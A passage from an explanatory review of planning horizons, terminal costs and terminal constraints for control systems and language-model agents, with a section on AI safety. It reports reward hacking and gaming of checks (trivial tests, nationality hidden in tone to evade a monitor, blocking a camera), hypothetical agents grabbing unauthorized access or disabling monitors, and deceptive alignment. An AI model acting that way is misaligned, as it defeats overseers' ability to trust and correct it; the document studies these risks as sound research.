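| Chose a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
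| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search doesn't solve the problem because it still ranks paths by their immediate scores. If more than eight bad links score higher than the good one, beam search discards the good one before its benefit appears.

The trap rates partly reflect the definition of a trap, which must have a high immediate score, so a method that follows immediate scores is especially likely to choose one. The rates also probably come from a selected subset of questions. An agent that chose traps 55.6% of the time and recovered from 5.4% of its errors could answer at most about 47% of questions correctly. In the main tests, however, step-by-step choice averaged about 71% and FLARE averaged 83%.

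An intervention gives stronger evidence that the first step matters. All the methods performed equally well when the researchers forced them to begin with a correct link, and all of them failed when forced to begin with a trap.

Planning could also make up for a weaker model. On the hardest set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE scored 73.9% in one agent framework, while the much larger GPT-4o, choosing step by step, scored 68.6%. In another framework, their scores were almost the same. FLARE's remaining failures came mostly from looping or stopping too early. A controller that always has a valid plan but no terminal cost can fail similarly, like the one-number controller that stayed at 0.66 forever.

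Wang and colleagues also tested FLARE on 200 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores in which some plausible actions lead to dead ends. ReAct, a standard method that alternates reasoning with single actions, succeeded in 61.3% of tasks. Adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. A similar tree search that committed to its whole plan reached 73.5%, but with 200 tasks its gap from FLARE could easily be due to chance. A policy trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4% without explicit search. Training can therefore make a policy account for some later consequences, much as a good value function lets a controller plan only one step ahead.

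### How badly a short lookahead can do

Wang and colleagues prove that no fixed depth of lookahead is enough for every task. Suppose a task lasts H steps, the planner counts only the rewards of the next k steps, and no single reward exceeds R. For any k smaller than H, there are tasks in which the planner falls short of the best possible total by at least

R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

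The proof constructs such a task from a series of identical choices between a good path and a decoy. Neither path gives any reward for the first k steps. At step k + 1, the good path gives a reward of R and the decoy gives nothing. The planner looks only k steps ahead, so it rates the two paths equally. It breaks the tie with an immediate score that favours the decoy, then makes the same mistake at the next choice. In a task of 31 steps, a planner with k = 2 can miss ten rewards, and one with k = 5 can miss five.

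The result describes the worst case, and the task has to match the planner's depth. One more step of lookahead would solve that particular task, and so would a terminal value at the same depth. The value would only have to rank the end of the good path above the end of the decoy, because the paths are otherwise tied.

### Lookahead or terminal cost?

FLARE's success is only partial evidence that terminal costs help. FLARE looks further ahead than step-by-step choice, uses the results to choose the first action and replans after every step, but it has no separate terminal cost. The language model's scores for FLARE's paths may partly reflect how promising the endings are, but the experiments don't separate this from how it scores the steps.

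The questions also took few steps to answer. Most in one set need one or two links, and those in another typically need two to four, so a three-step simulation often reaches the end of the task and leaves no later steps for a terminal cost to represent.

In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that is closer to a one-step planner with a terminal cost. At each step, a language model proposes up to eight actions and predicts the immediate result of each. An evaluator gives each result a cost from 0 to 100, based on progress and risk. The agent converts these costs into weights, uses the weights to choose an action and carries it out.

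With Gemma 4 26B, this agent solved 65.7% of ALFWorld tasks on the first try, compared with 20.1% for ReAct. With GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 64.9% and 38.8%. The gains were smaller on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, and with Qwen3.5 9B the agent did slightly worse than ReAct there.

Comparing scored outcomes accounted for less than half of the improvement. The agent also uses a memory of earlier attempts, and with Gemma it solved 60.4% of ALFWorld tasks even when it considered only one action at a time. Considering eight actions raised that by 5.3 percentage points, or about seven of the 134 tasks.

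Lu and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected loss at each step. Errors of up to ε in the evaluator's costs add at most 2ε to the bound, much as errors in a learned terminal cost do. But the bound measures errors against an ideal assessment of each action, which the agent doesn't have, so we can't use it to certify a particular agent.

The benefit of a terminal value is clearer in planning with learned **world models**, which predict how an environment responds to actions. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) examined TD-MPC2, which normally plans three steps ahead and adds a learned terminal value. They kept its world model but replaced the rest with a planner that minimised the distance to a goal over a chosen horizon.

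In two tasks, the controller had to swing a pole upright and balance it. Without the terminal value, it did little better than random with horizons of up to ten steps, and it needed horizons of 20 to 50 steps to swing the pole up. When the model had learned from exact measurements, these long horizons restored a score of about 900 out of 1,000. When it had learned from images, prediction errors accumulated and the scores levelled off at about 550 and 400. In a third task, reaching for a target, a horizon of one step was enough.

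The original controller also used a learned policy to suggest actions, so the terminal value may not explain the whole difference. Still, the experiment suggests that a short plan with a good terminal value can be better than a long one because the controller relies on its model for only three steps. Language agents would benefit in the same way if their predictions also get worse further into the future and they can reliably score the situations where their plans end.

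### Newer models and overlooked consequences

Wang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models, which were old by late 2026. Later experiments don't repeat their trap test, but some examine related faults.

In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) asked six models to write complete plans for 100 recipes and ran the plans in a simulated kitchen. They looked for latent failures, which don't interrupt the plan but spoil its result, such as using the same unwashed board for raw chicken and then for salad. At least one such failure occurred in 56 of GPT-5.4's plans and 29 of Claude Opus 4.6's.

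The researchers then told the models to predict the effects of each action and check for hazards before adding it to the plan. This reduced latent failures from 1.11 to 0.34 per plan for GPT-5.4, and from 1.06 to 0.30 for Claude. In a further test with GPT-5.4, checking for hazards alone halved the failures, but tracking the predicted state without checking for hazards made no difference.

These plans already ran to the end of the recipe, so a longer horizon wouldn't have helped. Replanning didn't help either. With ReAct, which received feedback after every action, GPT-5.4 made almost no errors that blocked an action, but its latent failures rose to 1.98 per plan. The feedback contained no sign of contamination, so it couldn't help the model correct it, and the extra actions created more opportunities for contamination.

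Feedback does help with other errors. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), every model did better when it chose one step at a time with feedback than when it wrote a whole plan.

Giving an agent a simulator may not be enough to make it look ahead. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many agents seldom used the simulator when it was optional, and that more capable models used it even less. Agents that did use it often simulated only one possible future, or ignored the result and relied on their own reasoning.

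The newest models may also need less help with planning. *Embo-Harness* (2026) tested recent models, including some from the GPT-6 generation, on handling objects with a robot. Adding a separate planning call to divide the task into subtasks took extra time and didn't improve performance. However, this call didn't compare simulated outcomes, so the result is weak evidence about methods like FLARE.

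### How much of a plan to commit to

An agent that can't observe everything must also decide how far ahead to plan using guesses. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two strategies. A conservative agent plans only as far as its observations allow, for example to the next unexplored room. An aggressive agent guesses the missing facts, plans all the way to the goal, and replans when the environment rejects an action.

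In one test, agents searched for a coin in a building of nine rooms without knowing how the rooms were connected. Some aggressive agents received statistics about the connections, such as that room 3 is west of room 8 in 83% of cases. The table averages the results for three models that wrote their plans directly:

| Strategy | Failed attempts per task | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.04 | 4.4 |
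| Aggressive, without statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Aggressive at first, then conservative, with statistics | 1.05 | 2.9 |

All strategies solved nearly every task. Without statistics, guessing saved few calls and caused many failures. With statistics, it saved about 40% of the calls but still caused more failures than the conservative strategy. The two main strategies showed a similar trade-off in a household test based on ALFWorld, where models could rely on common sense about where objects belong.

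The pattern was less consistent when the models translated each task into a formal language and a conventional planning program found the plan. In the household test, the conservative version of this method failed more often than the aggressive one. In the coin test, the aggressive version often wrote likely connections into the formal description as if they were certain. The statistics were accurate, so the study didn't measure how much harm inaccurate ones would do.

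Huang and colleagues recommend full plans when reliable background knowledge is available and mistakes are easy to undo, and conservative plans when mistakes are serious or irreversible. The advice is sensible, but their experiments test only part of it. A rejected action left the simulated environment unchanged, so the agent could always try again, whereas an agent that deletes the wrong file may not be able to.

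## Does a terminal cost bring back the long-term concern that a short horizon was meant to remove?

A terminal cost often does bring back long-term concern. A short horizon limits how far ahead a planner searches, but a terminal cost can account for everything after that point, including the later benefits of holding more power or having misled an overseer. Much depends on where the terminal cost comes from. If a program learns it from outcomes, the agent may act like a long-term planner. If it comes from people judging each action before its consequences appear, the agent has reason to pursue later benefits only where those people expect them, though it will usually perform less well.

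Here, an agent is "concerned" with an outcome if the value of that outcome affects what the agent does, whether or not the agent has feelings.

### Why short horizons appeal to safety researchers

Control engineers add terminal costs because controllers that neglect the future perform badly. Some AI safety researchers see the same neglect as a safeguard, since much of the behaviour they fear involves accepting a loss now for a benefit later. An agent might behave well during testing so that its developers release it, or it might work to acquire money and permissions that its present task doesn't require. An agent that gives no weight to later benefits has no reason to do either. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post on an AI safety forum, applies this reasoning to deceptive alignment, in which a model complies with its trainers only to protect its own, different aims.

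In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that an AI with a short horizon could still do useful long-term work. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally within a year but don't know how. An AI proposes one step at a time, and its reward depends only on how you rate the latest proposal. If you can recognise good steps, even ones you couldn't have thought of, the AI gets the most reward by proposing steps that lead to the money. Carlsmith considers this quite a bit safer than building an AI that aims at the distant result.

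Carlsmith also lists reasons for doubt. People may be unable to judge the steps that matter most. Developers may not control which aims an AI ends up with. Someone could probably turn a powerful short-term system into a long-term one fairly easily, and systems trained directly for long-term results may work better. Carlsmith thinks developers might well train such systems anyway.

Shortening the horizon also does not make an agent steadily safer. An agent that plans a month ahead may use up resources that a longer-term planner would conserve, just as the short-sighted battery controller emptied its battery at nightfall. A short enough horizon ends before an elaborate harmful plan can benefit the agent, but how short it must be depends on how quickly the agent can act. A very capable agent might do serious damage within hours. A short horizon does not stop an agent from taking opportunities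 already within reach. An agent that would never spend weeks working towards control of its reward signal may still take control if a single action is enough.

### A deadline, a moving window and a terminal cost

Suppose an agent orders supplies for a company every day for 100 days. On any day it can obtain administrator access that it isn't supposed to have. This takes 1 unit of effort that day and saves 0.5 units on every later day. The agent's objective is to minimise its effort, with no penalty for the extra access.

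| What the agent counts | Later savings counted on day 1 | Does it obtain access? |
|---|---|---|
| Costs up to a fixed deadline on day 10 | 4.5 | yes |
| Costs today and tomorrow, with the window moving forward each day | 0.5 | no |
| Costs today and tomorrow, plus an exact terminal cost for the remaining days | 49.5 | yes |

A fixed deadline removes only the incentives that depend on what happens after it. The agent with a deadline on day 10 obtains access at once because it can gain nine days of savings. On day 9 it would no longer do so, because one day of savings is less than the cost of obtaining access.

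This agent may also leave the storeroom empty on day 10. That isn't a fault if the job ends then, and stability isn't relevant, as with the batch process discussed earlier. But if the company has to carry on, the empty storeroom is a failure by the company's standard, even though the agent has minimised the cost it was built to minimise.

The agent with a two-day window never obtains access, because it never counts more than one day of savings. But it also rejects every legitimate investment with the same costs and benefits, such as reorganising the storeroom.

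A moving window also leads the agent to abandon its own plans. An agent's preferences are **time-consistent** if the relative weight of any two future dates stays the same as those dates approach. Preferences with a fixed deadline are time-consistent, since days 8 and 9 count equally whether the agent is planning on day 1 or day 7. Ordinary discounting is time-consistent too, because each day always counts γ times as much as the day before. With a two-day window, however, the agent gives Wednesday no weight when it plans on Monday, but gives it the same weight as Tuesday when it plans on Tuesday. So on Monday it plans Tuesday's actions without regard to Wednesday, and on Tuesday it revises them to take Wednesday into account.

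The three-step planner in the one-number example behaved the same way. Each of its plans let the state grow after the first step, but it always replanned before carrying out that part.

This inconsistency may cause a harmful plan to fail if the plan needs the agent's later decisions to go along with it. But it also means overseers can't rely on the agent's plan to predict what the agent will do. An agent that foresees changing its mind may even have a reason to restrict its later choices.

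### How a one-step planner can have long-term concerns

Adding an exact terminal cost to the two-day window reverses the agent's decision about access. The agent still searches only two days ahead, but the cost-to-go at the end of its plan is 49 units lower if it has access. This follows from Bellman's equation, which implies that a one-step planner with the exact cost-to-go chooses the same actions as an infinite-horizon planner.

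Search depth is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead an agent's concern reaches. AlphaZero's network can choose a move without any search, but the choice reflects an estimate of who will eventually win. TD-MPC2 normally plans three steps ahead, but its learned terminal value includes rewards from long after that.

Even an inaccurate terminal cost can bring an incentive back. In the example, the agent chooses to obtain access once the terminal cost credits access with more than 0.5 units of later savings, which is about 1% of the true amount.

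However, a terminal cost restores concern only for the things it measures. If the company writes a terminal cost that depends on nothing but the amount of stock left in the storeroom, the agent will keep the storeroom supplied and still have no reason to obtain access. The terminal costs in the aircraft and building examples are of this kind. They score a few physical quantities, such as altitude or temperature, and improve control without rewarding anything that resembles a search for power. This works when a designer can list what matters at the end of a plan, which is much harder for an agent with a broad task. (A terminal set avoids pricing the future at all, because it only restricts where a plan may end.)

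### Which incentives return

A program that learns the terminal cost from experience assigns a low terminal cost to any state from which the total cost turned out to be low, whatever the reason. If extra access saved effort during training, states with extra access get a low terminal cost. If the overseer gave higher rewards when misled, so do states in which the overseer is misled. This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it. The first incentives to return are those for behavior that lowered the total cost in training, although a neural network may extend them to new situations.

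The value of a state also depends on what the agent is expected to do next. Suppose a harmful strategy has two steps, disabling a monitor and then exploiting its absence, and the first step brings no benefit without the second. A value function that assumes the most profitable continuation will credit disabling the monitor with the full benefit of the second step, while one that assumes an honest continuation will give it no credit, because an honest agent would not exploit the monitor's absence. A one-step planner will therefore disable the monitor under the first value function but not the second, even though the reward and search depth are the same.

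### Approval in place of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method on this difference. Their aim is to prevent **reward hacking**, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. They are concerned with multi-step hacks, where at least two steps are needed together and neither is enough alone. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) works as follows:

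1. The agent takes an action and receives the immediate reward.
2. An overseer estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person, a model trained on human judgements or a hand-written rule, but must not use the action's observed consequences.
3. The training program adds the two numbers and makes the action more or less likely according to the total. Rewards from later steps have no effect on this update.

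Ordinary reinforcement learning would add up the rewards of all later steps instead. To prevent this, the program cuts each recorded episode into single steps before it trains on them.

MONA's approval serves as a terminal value. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version that sums the rewards over M steps and adds the approval for the state that follows, which is the MPC objective with rewards in place of costs. One difference is that MPC solves a planning problem each time it acts, while MONA uses the short horizon in training and produces a policy that can act without solving such a problem.

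According to a theorem in the paper, an agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and thereby raise its score. Ordinary training gives the agent this incentive for every later state and reward, while MONA limits it to the next state, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent may therefore still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer, but not by preparing a deception that raises its score several steps later.

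### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two that used a language model, both methods received the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether later rewards influenced earlier actions.

In one of these, a coding task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. Another model graded the test cases for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem, and the program's reward depended mainly on how many of these tests it passed. The agent could therefore write simple tests that all had the same answer, and then a program that did little more than return that answer. Ordinary training taught the agent to cheat in roughly this way. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent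 had a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on those tests.

The pattern held on average over ten training runs per method. The researchers had to tell the model it was a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve, and they believe this subtly affected its learning.

The second task was to review loan applications. The agent rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitoring model penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

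Agents with ordinary training exceeded that limit while receiving almost no penalties. They conveyed nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the teacher was Welsh, the agent wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but when she was English, it warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. Changing only the nationality on the applications greatly reduced these agents' scores, which confirmed that their decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agents scored close to the 0.4 limit, and changing the nationality did not affect their scores.

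The monitor probably didn't cause the concealment. The team later found that they had accidentally reversed the penalty in one run, so mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the results were almost the same. They suspect the model's earlier safety training had already made it reluctant to mention nationality openly.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box entering the hole, so the agent should score only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

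For this game, the researchers calculated the approval from the value function of a policy that pushes in a single box. With a horizon of one step, the agent learned to do the same. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with large errors, it performed well without hacking at some horizons. With no approval, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

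*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes its final figures for the neural-network version of the game from the MONA team's released data. With ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. The 91.5% figure probably comes from a selected run, because Farquhar and colleagues plot the best of three runs by observed reward and report that two of the three learned to hack.

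### What happens when approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the exact value function of an optimal policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal over the full horizon. They offer this as proof that MONA can perform well, but it also confirms the argument about terminal costs and raises a safety concern. In Camera Dropbox, pushing in the second box adds 1 to the reward, and the extra steps subtract at most 0.50 because a game lasts at most 50 steps. The optimal policy for the measured reward therefore blocks the camera whenever there is time to push in both boxes. If the approval came from that policy's value function, a one-step agent would learn to block the camera too.

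Another of their theorems shows that when approval is based on the value of following an expert's policy, the trained agent earns at least as much as the expert. The improvement can be large, as in the one-number example, where a mediocre rule supplied a terminal cost good enough for nearly optimal control. An agent can thus do much better than the policy behind its terminal cost when each improvement is worthwhile by itself. But it can't easily find a strategy whose unusual steps are worthwhile only in combination. This excludes multi-step hacks that the expert wouldn't complete, along with brilliant strategies of the same form.

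The protection fails if the assumed continuation completes the hack. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task by replacing the overseer's prediction with an actual trial. A frozen copy of a model read the rewritten application and made the decision, and the result of that decision served as approval. The agent could not influence its own later rewards, yet it again learned to encode nationality in the tone of the text. The frozen model completed the hack by responding to that tone, without identifying it as a sign of nationality.

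The researchers therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest method, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves only actions that would help. This is very restrictive, so the researchers expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues the task. Delegating the prediction carries more risk. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the coded nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning that the agent was cheating. In the method that depends most on outcomes, the overseer waits for the real outcome and uses it as approval, which makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

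Heath began to test this ranking with an approval signal learned from examples. One simple model estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails in most games has little opportunity to hack. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the low success rate may reflect the short training more than the method. Most settings also had only a single run. Heath's figures for the original comparison came from released data, so they aren't an independent replication.

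### The price of relying on human foresight

An agent trained with MONA learns long-term strategies only to the extent that its overseer can see their value. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a famous move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, made in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Expert players thought the move was a mistake until they saw how the game developed. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so MONA would have had difficulty producing it. In Go the reward is winning, so this caution has no benefit. Where the reward is a flawed measure of what people want, the overseer can't tell whether a strategy they don't understand is brilliant or exploits the flaw.

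The researchers propose MONA for later systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for the systems of 2025, because they thought developers could mostly detect and correct those systems' hacks. A developer might use it earlier if even rare, well-hidden failures would be unacceptable.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding task, an agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, without any preparation in the earlier step. Developers must therefore choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge, and these might have to be very short for a very capable agent.

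Lengthening the optimisation horizon generally makes an agent more capable and more likely to find hacks, but there are exceptions. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91. An agent with a short horizon can also find a hack by accident if the preparation happens to be rewarding in itself. They consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, which is plausible, but their theorems don't establish it.

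### Long-term aims from short-term training

The incentives in training don't fully determine what an agent will aim for afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Richard Ngo's 2020 arguments against myopic training. One difficulty is that an immediate reward may depend on a forecast. Suppose an agent adds one feature to an app in each training episode, and a manager immediately rewards it according to how many users the manager expects the feature to attract over the next year. The agent might get high rewards by learning to forecast user numbers itself and choosing the feature with the best forecast. It would then choose actions for their effects over the next year, even though every training episode ended within minutes.

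This need not defeat the purpose of human approval during training. If the agent discovers a way to gain users that the manager doesn't foresee, the agent gets no extra reward for using it. The danger is that the agent adopts user growth as its own aim and pursues it by unforeseen means once the manager stops judging each step. MONA's experiments measured behaviour in the training tasks, so they provide little evidence of whether this happens.

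*Open Problems with Myopia* makes a related distinction between myopic training and myopic cognition, in which the agent's own reasoning has a short horizon. Only myopic cognition would remove the motive to deceive, and the post acknowledges that nobody has defined it precisely. Even an agent that cares only about the present might act as if it cared about the future. In one example, pressing a button gives the agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. A short-sighted agent should always press it. But if the agent believes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does, it may conclude that if it presses, its predecessor also pressed and its score will be −9, whereas if it doesn't press, its score will be 0. It then leaves the button alone, as a long-term planner would.

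Uncertainty about the date can have the same effect. If pressing the button takes 10 points from every episode after the thousandth, and the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is already past that point, it expects a higher score in the present episode if it doesn't press. By analogy, a model that can't tell whether it is in training or in use might behave deceptively for an immediate benefit.

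These cases require an agent that reasons in unusual ways about copies of itself or its own place in time, and ordinary training gives little reward for doing so. A more practical risk comes from how developers select models. If they update each model on single-day results but keep only the models that did best over fifty days, they favour models that accept a lower score today for higher scores later. The effective horizon is then fifty days, even though each update uses only one day's results.

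## Can a terminal constraint make an AI agent leave things in order without giving it long-term aims?

In principle it can, if people can check the required end state when the plan ends and someone other than the agent can take over from there. The designer requires every plan to end in such a state and gives the agent no credit for what happens afterwards. Engineers have tested automated vehicles that plan this way, usually with a safe stop as the end state. The idea is largely untested for AI agents with broad tasks, and a badly chosen constraint could give the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

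### Passing a test instead of earning a score

The supply-ordering agent from the earlier example plans two days ahead. It may let the company's storeroom run empty, but it doesn't obtain administrator access, because doing so takes 1 unit of effort and saves only 0.5 units within its plan. An exact terminal cost would make it keep the storeroom stocked, but also obtain access.

Suppose the company instead requires every plan to end with three days' stock in the storeroom and an up-to-date list of open orders that the purchasing staff can read. The agent now has to restock. It can ordinarily do this without administrator access, so it still has no reason to obtain that access.

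A terminal cost ranks all end states, so the agent gains from reaching a better one, whereas a terminal constraint only separates acceptable end states from unacceptable ones. If ending with three days' stock is acceptable, ending with ten is worth no more. Similarly, the agent has no preference between two acceptable end states that differ only in how much power it holds.

This indifference can reduce performance. In the one-number example, a controller with a terminal set but no terminal cost left the state at 0.66, the edge of the set. The supplies agent will likewise keep only the minimum stock, even when a discount makes it worth buying more. The company therefore has to choose a set whose worst state is good enough.

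The test must also concern facts that people can check when the plan ends. If the company required "a state from which the business will prosper for ten years", the agent would have to choose actions for their effects over ten years, so the constraint would give it a long-term aim. With a checkable test, the designer does the long-term reasoning in advance by making sure that a successor can cope from every state that passes.

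*A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (Vats, Xia and Figueroa, 2026) gives a simple example of this reasoning. The robot follows a fixed motion rule that is known to bring it close to a target and keep it there. If the area around the target is free of obstacles, a simulation only has to cover the motion up to that area to certify safety for all time.

### Vehicles that always keep a way to stop

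*Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek and Althoff, 2018) defines safety recursively to rule out plans that end just before an unavoidable collision. A state is safe if a collision-free path leads from it to another safe state. Pek and Althoff start from states in which the car is stopped in a permitted place behind another stopped vehicle, then work backwards to states in which the car is moving.

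In practice the car uses two quick tests, which identify only part of the safe set. It checks whether it could brake in time if the vehicle ahead made an emergency stop, and whether it could swerve into the next lane. Suppose the car can brake at 4 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, and the vehicle ahead at 5 m/s². At 50 km/h, the braking test then requires a gap of about 9 metres if the vehicle ahead is travelling at the same speed, and about 28 metres if the obstacle is stationary.

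Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, built these tests into a real car:

1. An ordinary planner proposes a comfortable path, based on what other road users will probably do.
2. A verifier works out everything that other road users could legally do, and finds the last point on the path from which the car can still escape.
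3. From that point, the verifier plans a fail-safe path that ends in a safe state.
4. If it finds one, the car may follow the proposed path up to that point. Otherwise the car continues with its last verified plan, including the fail-safe part.

The car starts at a standstill, which is safe, and from then on it always has a verified plan. This is the argument for recursive feasibility, with an emergency manoeuvre as the terminal controller. The ordinary planner doesn't have to account for safety. In one test, Pek and Althoff used a malicious planner that aimed for random speeds and weaved from side to side, and the car still stopped in front of a foam dummy. The car stayed safe in all 127 test drives.

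Pek and Althoff also applied the verifier to recordings of people driving a 17-kilometre route near Munich. In the drive with the most interventions, it verified 98.36% of 6,157 situations. About half of the other 101 were unsafe, mostly because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. Most false alarms arose because the software lacked certain right-of-way rules. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

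The guarantee holds only while other road users obey the law. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) call this standard legal safety in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*. Choosing the safe set also takes judgement. *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (2023) uses a full stop, which assumes that pedestrians don't walk into a stationary car. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) points out that a full stop isn't safe for some manoeuvres. *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) requires only that each plan end where the car could still brake safely, because requiring a complete stop within every plan would severely limit performance.

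### Keeping future tasks possible

Among AI proposals, a close relative is a reward for leaving the environment usable. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that side effects matter because people may want other tasks done later in the same place. If an agent breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room, nobody can put flowers in that vase afterwards. When the agent finishes its task, it therefore receives an extra reward of

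β × (the average of γⁿ over possible future tasks)

where n is the number of steps the agent would need to complete a future task from the state it has left behind. Here γ is the discount factor, and β sets the weight of future tasks. Each future task consists of reaching one particular state, and an impossible task contributes nothing. The agent also receives a small fraction of this reward, 1 − γ, at every earlier step.

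A simpler method rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting state, but this fails when the task requires an irreversible action. Once an agent has broken an egg for an omelette, it has already lost that reward, so setting the kitchen on fire would not reduce the reward any further.

The reward for future tasks also creates a bad incentive. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a belt towards a person who will eat it. No future task can use the dish once it is eaten, so the agent takes it off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. To prevent it, they introduce a **baseline policy**, such as doing nothing, and calculate the number of steps n′ that each future task would need if the agent had followed the baseline from the start. The reward for a future task becomes γ to the power of n or n′, whichever is larger. If the person would have eaten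 the sushi under the baseline, n′ is infinite for tasks that need it, and saving it earns nothing. They prove that in a deterministic environment, no policy earns more of this reward than the baseline.

The comparison has to be with what would have happened if the agent had never started the task. Suppose an agent opens the door of a house to go to a shop, and the wind will break a vase if the door stays open. If the comparison restarted at each step, the broken vase would count as the default outcome once the door was open, and the agent would have no reason to close the door. Compared with never having left the house, the broken vase is a loss, so the agent closes the door.

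The table shows the average number of unwanted effects per episode in four small grid worlds. The agent can interfere with the sushi, break a vase, push a box into a corner, or trap two boxes while collecting coins.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
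| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Only the neural network could handle a larger version with three boxes, where it left an average of 1.04 side effects.

This reward is a terminal cost with its sign reversed, because better final states earn more reward and the agent weighs that reward against its current task. The baseline brings it closer to a constraint, because once the agent has left a future task as easy as the baseline would have, making the task even easier adds no reward.

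Two problems remain if the aim is an orderly hand-over. The reward measures the agent's own ability to complete future tasks, as *Be Considerate* (2021) observes. An agent that kept the only key to a room would lose nothing by this measure, although nobody else could get in. Krakovna and colleagues also leave open how to choose the baseline. If the supplies agent had run the storeroom for months, "doing nothing from the start" would mean an empty storeroom, so the agent could leave it empty without any penalty. (Both examples are extrapolations from the formula, not results from the experiments.)

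### Safe sets for language-model agents

Many safeguards for language-model agents block a dangerous action and then do nothing. If the agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, doing nothing causes a crash. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard trained to detect when the agent is about to leave a safe set and replace its action.

They begin with a margin ℓ that is negative when something has gone wrong. For a shopping agent, the margin is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. The value V of a situation is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best to avoid failure:

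V(now) = max over actions of min[ ℓ(next), V(next) ]

The safe set contains every situation where V is at least zero. Unlike the usual cost-to-go, V is a minimum and not a sum, so later gains can't make up for a failure. The safeguard, called ReGuard, lets an action through unchanged if it predicts that the agent can stay safe afterwards. Otherwise it substitutes the action with the highest expected safety margin. Like a constraint, it doesn't rank the actions it lets through.

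Pandya and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to estimate V from text. In a driving simulation, ReGuard read descriptions of the obstacles and chose to steer left, right or straight ahead. It reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85.2% for a controller that knew the exact physical state. In the shopping test, the agent could remove up to five items before checkout to bring a cart under $50. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, and the small model without this training succeeded with five, but eight carts are too few to show much.

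The researchers also used ReGuard to supervise other driving agents. A monitor that only halted the agent produced no more successful runs than no monitor at all. Adding a separately trained recovery policy to that monitor helped little, because the monitor checked only one step ahead and often triggered too late. ReGuard did better because it learned the safe set and the recovery policy together.

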